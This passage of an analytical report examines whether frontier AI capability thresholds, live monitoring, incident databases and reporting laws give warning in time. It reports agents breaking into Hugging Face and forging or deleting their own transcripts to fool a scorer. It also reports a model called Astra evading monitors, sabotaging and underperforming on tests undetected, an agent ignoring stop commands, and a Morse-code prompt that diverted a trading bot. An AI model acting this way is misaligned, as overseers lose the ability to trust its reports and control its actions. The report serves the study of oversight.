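The model scores 5.4 points, so the developer sets the alarm at 5.4. If the developer later drops levels 4 and 5 to save money, the same model scores only 3.9. A model would then need a horizon about seven times the threshold to score 5.4 of the 6 points still available. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the alarm would come ten months late. If the developer also drops level 3, only 3 points remain and the alarm can never go off.

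The logistic estimate avoids this because it accounts for each task's difficulty. A 50% success rate at level 3 puts the horizon at level 3, whether or not anyone ran levels 4 and 5. A developer could also fix the weighted score by lowering the alarm to 3.9 when it shortens the test. But to calculate that figure, the developer must know how often a model at the threshold would succeed at each level, which the logistic curve provides.

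The simulation favors the logistic estimate. The simulated models succeed and fail exactly as a logistic curve predicts, so a method that fits such a curve is bound to do well. The simulated tests also get harder as the models improve, so there are always some failures to fit. Real test suites stay the same for months, so models can reach the point of passing every task, as they nearly did on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking suite. The logistic estimate then breaks down.

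Bova also sets the budget as a share of the full cost, which doubles whenever the horizon does. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a fixed sum that pays for a full test this year would pay for only a tenth of one next year. Falling prices for running models would offset part of the increase.

### What holds a test up

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should need only a day, but staff first have to get access to the model and use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold. They then have to fix any software that breaks and any faulty tasks, and reviewers check for cheating afterwards. A two-week delay matters little by itself, because models' time horizons grow by only about 9% in that time.

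Outsiders wait longer for test results. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. At the latest pace, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. METR also cannot test every model, and in May it still had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Measuring how long the hardest tasks take people is even slower. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. At the same rate, a 2,000-hour task would cost at least $100,000 and take one person a year, during which agents' time horizons would grow tenfold. METR can hire more people to time more tasks at once, but this doesn't shorten each attempt,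 so testers will have to rely on estimates for the longest tasks.

Each long task has a large effect on the estimates because there are so few of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to eight hours or to 20 hours.

Test results can also go out of date when the developer updates the model, as with Mythos Preview, or when users let it use more tokens. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

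Some thresholds have a delay built into their definition. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical ability in AI research is that a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm this sign. OpenAI lists an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that is much harder to test.

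Anthropic has a comparable threshold, which is progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR's interval for the company's speed-up, roughly 1.3 to 3, includes that threshold, so we can't tell from the best outside measurement whether Anthropic has crossed it. In February, Anthropic had already said that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

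### The alarm over Astra

The clearest trial of the system so far came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had tested for a few days and not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

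Confirmation took 25 more days, partly because an existing test had become too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might also have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

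The warning came before release, as the framework mainly requires, but too late for OpenAI's own preparations. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 18 August, 11 days after the warning, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. OpenAI had paused some training but continued smaller runs.

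The thresholds had also given no useful warning of the intrusion into Hugging Face a month earlier. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High rather than Critical, but a capability threshold does not show what a model below it will do with its safeguards off.

### Setting the alarm early

A developer can prepare harder tests before it needs them. Karnofsky suggests describing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Researchers can then design tests that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass, so failing one is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a model passes the limit eval itself, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real, because no harder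 test is practical.

Such tests must be designed for models much more capable than today's. The UK institute took five months to build its hardest simulated network. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.6-fold in five months and 26-fold in 17 months. A test that takes five months to build and should stay useful for a year after that therefore needs tasks about 26 times as long as those today's best models can manage.

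Another remedy is to put the alarm below the threshold. Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to go off when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If tests are i months apart, and the developer needs s months to finish testing and put safeguards in place, the alarm should go off at

threshold / 2^((i + s)/d)

Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 160 hours, tests are six months apart and safeguards take a month to put in place. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the alarm has to be set at about 42 hours to leave enough time. A developer that still assumed a doubling time of seven months would set it at 80 hours. A model just under 80 hours would then not trigger the alarm, and its successors would reach 160 hours in 3.6 months, more than three months before the safeguards were ready.

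The margin must also cover measurement error. A cautious developer would compare the top of a model's interval with the alarm level, which for Opus 4.6 means using 66 hours instead of 12. Anthropic's early policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer in training scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a simpler approach, in which the company has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

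Forecasts can also trigger action directly. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached its Critical threshold or are "forecasted to reach" it, and Google says it may test more often if progress is shrinking its safety margin. But most forecasts made for 2026 were too low, so forecasts would need to improve to be useful for this. A forecaster's median date is also the wrong trigger, because half the time a model will cross the threshold earlier. A developer that can tolerate a 10% risk of being late should act on the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a crossing.

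Tests can't give warning in time if staff are already using the model before it is tested. Google's framework ties its full assessment to external release, although it requires safeguards for some risky internal uses. OpenAI has done the most to address this problem since the summer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI brought in four outside groups, including METR, to assess its models and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Earlier testing also carries risk, as the July accidents showed.

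### The cost of false alarms

An alarm set far below the threshold will sometimes go off for a model that is not dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that safeguards should prevent more harm than they cause, and counts delays to useful products as part of that harm. The burden can be large. OpenAI held back its biggest planned training run until 28 August and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

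OpenAI probably gave a false alarm in 2025 when it raised its rating for AI help with biological and similar weapons. In the later laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to novices. The extra restrictions that came with the higher rating have also affected users with legitimate questions.

The best reply is that an early alarm need not lead to a halt. It can lead instead to extra tests and early preparation, which are far less disruptive. When a model sets off one of Google's alerts, the company first assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level, and if it is not very close, the company can move the alert. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether it has.

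Fast growth also makes most false alarms short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an alarm set at a third of the threshold goes off less than six months before the real crossing, so the developer is mostly adopting safeguards it would soon have needed anyway. In Astra's case, confirmation came 25 days after "cannot rule out". This argument fails if progress stalls just below the threshold, or if the test measures the wrong ability, as the written tests in biology may have done. The developer could then keep unnecessary safeguards in place for years, and would need some way to relax them.

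## Can harms be noticed soon enough once agents are in use?

Only live monitoring by the company that runs an agent gives warning fast enough to stop an attack in progress. Threat reports, incident databases and legal filings arrive weeks or months later. They can show which harms are becoming more common, though they miss a great deal.

### Live monitoring

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can read the commands an agent sends, the reasoning it writes before each command, or the calculations inside the model.

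OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a monitor with four automated layers. The first consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that check the model's internal calculations for warning patterns. The next three are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, while people handle the response.

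An invented example shows why a company would want several layers of monitoring. Suppose 100 of ten million agent runs are harmful. The first layer catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each later layer keeps 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Layers applied | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
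| One | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Three | 89 | 25 | 78% |

Staff must investigate 114 alarms instead of about 10,000, but 11 harmful runs go undetected. The example also assumes that the layers' errors are independent. An agent that writes misleading reasoning might evade every layer that reads it.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Over the summer, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and this monitoring takes significant computing power.

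OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes this claim and concludes that monitoring did not fail in July, because it wasn't running. That is fair, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on an attack OpenAI already knew about, and the monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the agents' activity since late May.

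In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the monitoring OpenAI had in July and found several weaknesses.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the agents researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. According to Henry, the investigators found successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All were small, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones.

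Activation probes could help here because they do not rely on what the agent writes. Henry notes that, as far as the reports on the intrusion show, nobody examined the main model's internal calculations during the attack. Such methods are still young, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most of them struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

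AI agents' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

A fall in alarms is hard to interpret because a monitor may catch a smaller share of one model's misbehaviour than another's. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol if the monitor catches the same share of both models' misbehaviour, but just as often if it catches 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so the improvement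 is probably real, but the flags alone cannot show how large it is.

Monitoring real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI to find misbehaviour from how users respond to a model. This works only after a user has noticed something wrong, so it would be much less useful when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was.

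### What developers choose to publish

Outsiders learn what a developer's monitoring has caught only if the developer tells them. Anthropic's threat reports are the main example of such disclosure about misuse, but they don't cover attackers who run open-weight models privately, and they come late. Anthropic took about two months to publish the 2025 espionage case, and its 2026 report came out up to nine months after the activity it describes.

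OpenAI reports accidents on a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has sections for July, August and September 2026. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

Such disclosures are useful for learning how attacks and accidents happen, but their number is a poor way to compare companies. A developer that publishes many may have worse models, or it may search harder for problems and hide fewer of them.

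### Counting incidents from the news

Public databases cover many developers at once, but they rely heavily on what journalists choose to write about. The AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes, according to TechRound. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026 and groups 11 of them under agents, hacking and operational misuse.

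In one of the 11, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop. In another, someone reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

The figure of 11 is an imprecise count of incidents with agents. It includes an alleged scheme in which criminals used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites, which does not require an agent. It excludes robotaxis, which are in a different group. Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products, counts systems that drive as agents in its *Agent Incident Registry*. Applying that rule here would add at least nine robotaxi cases and nearly double the total.

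The editors' choices also affect the trend in the database as a whole. Atherton counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and the numbering in Atherton's next roundup implies 109 from February to April. The count then rose 36% to 148. At least 15 of those 148 entries, equal to more than a third of the increase, came from Kosovo, where election coverage had prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

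Incidents are also listed late. The OpenClaw email incident happened on 23 February, but its entry has a higher number than one for an event on 4 June, so the database took more than three months to list it. Several agent incidents from the end of July missed that quarter's roundup. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years keep changing for the same reason.

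Epidemiologists face the same problem with late reports of disease. If a database usually lists 40% of incidents within three months, and it has listed 20 for a month that ended three months ago, the best estimate of that month's total is 50. TIME reports that a researcher named Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database and others on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance. The correction works only if the share listed within three months stays fairly stable, and a sudden search through Kosovo's newspapers would change it.

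The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news reports and had recorded about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share can fall even when incidents increase, so the drop does not mean AI has become safer. For example, if incidents rise from 100 to 150 while all AI stories rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the share falls from 10% to 7.5%.

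The OECD monitor's total also includes warnings. In one case, its AI classifier applied the label "hazard" to an article about the data that autonomous agents can access. A forecaster who wants a date for the first harm has to remove such cases.

Social media posts may reveal agent misbehaviour that newspapers never report. *Scheming in the Wild*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, covers the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, when X users posted the more than 180,000 transcripts it examined. It found 698 incidents related to scheming, and the count grew 4.9-fold in six months, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. At that rate, the count doubles about every 2.6 months, faster than METR's latest pace for task length. But people share transcripts because they are striking, and both the number of agents and interest in their misbehaviour were growing.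 If use tripled over the same period, incidents per use would have risen by only about 60%.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

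| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | This materially raises catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to elicit it |

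A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Binance lost over $6 billion, but that theft would probably not qualify because attackers directed it and the AI tool's share of the work is unclear.

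The law therefore covers few near misses. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as such if nobody is hurt. Only the rule on deception can apply before any harm happens.

The law also did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

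A duty to report would not have made the news public sooner. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public voluntarily. A stricter law would matter most for a developer that preferred to stay silent. Even then, the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6.

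The law applies even to models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public will learn little from any of this, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a victim need not wait for the developer to report.

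The law covers a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so the state will have to lower the limit or add another test. Starting in 2027, the law says a state department must recommend changes to the definition every year.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets reporting deadlines, counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An intrusion like July's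 fits these categories better than it fits California's. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm, which excludes near misses. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models that are not yet on the market, such as the main model in the July intrusion.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Victims usually see only the traffic an agent generates. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered that its own models were behind it.

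*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses logs of what agents do and identifiers that would tell outsiders they are dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. An identifier would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, because nobody knew who owned the agent. Identifiers would help less against behavior like that seen in July, when some agents used other people's exposed credentials and Mythos 5 created fake identities. The company running the agent, or the network it uses, would have to attach an identifier that the agent could not remove, and criminals with open-weight models would leave it off.

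Attempts to measure agent traffic have the same weakness. A website can count agents that identify themselves, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look like a person, and one using stolen keys looks like their owner. Such counts, like Anthropic's figures for agent activity on GitHub, do not show which agents are doing harm. They are more useful for tracking adoption, and they can help turn a number of incidents into a rate.

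Outsiders also know little about the safeguards on agents already in use. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agents and found that developers shared plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about their safety. About a fifth of the agents had a published safety policy.

Logs help investigators after an incident, but only if they can afford to analyse them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the July intrusion spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

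The main objection to logs and identifiers is privacy. An agent that reads someone's email and pays their bills leaves a detailed record of that person's life, which an employer, a government or a thief could misuse. In monitoring Astra, OpenAI already uses automated systems to check what customers' agents do. Developers could reduce the risk by deleting records quickly and letting people read only the runs a monitor has flagged, but deleting records quickly would have hidden the Opus 4.6 break-in.

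### How late is too late?

KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Even spread over a full day, that is about one every five seconds. The table uses this slower pace and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months to show how much can happen before each kind of warning arrives.

| Warning | Delay | Growth in task length | Actions by a similar campaign |
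|---|---|---|---|
| Live alert that staff act on within an hour | 1 hour | None | 700 |
| Report to California, after discovery | 15 days | 1.1 times | 255,000 |
| AI Incident Database, OpenClaw case | At least 101 days | 1.9 times | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 threat report, oldest cases | About 9 months | 5.7 times | 4.7 million |
| California's annual summary | Up to 12 months | 10 times | 6.2 million |

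Forecasters can still track a trend even with the longer delays. If incidents double every d months and a database lists each one L months late, its latest monthly count is too low by a factor of 2^(L/d), but the count still doubles every d months. If d and L are both four months, the database shows 40 incidents when there are really 80, and four months later it shows 80 when there are really 160. A forecaster who knows the delay can correct for it.

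Such a correction can't help a victim, who needs a warning before the attack is over. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two days, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began bulk theft at one company within a few hours of first gaining access. A 15-day deadline could help other companies prepare for a similar attack, but it is too long to help the company already under attack.

When an agent can delete a database with a single command, even noticing the harm within an hour is too late, so software has to check each command before it runs. Anthropic's auto mode, which does this in Claude Code, blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the company's experiment. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within six attempts (1 − 0.89⁶). Shutting the agent down after the first blocked dangerous command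 would keep its chance of success at 11%.
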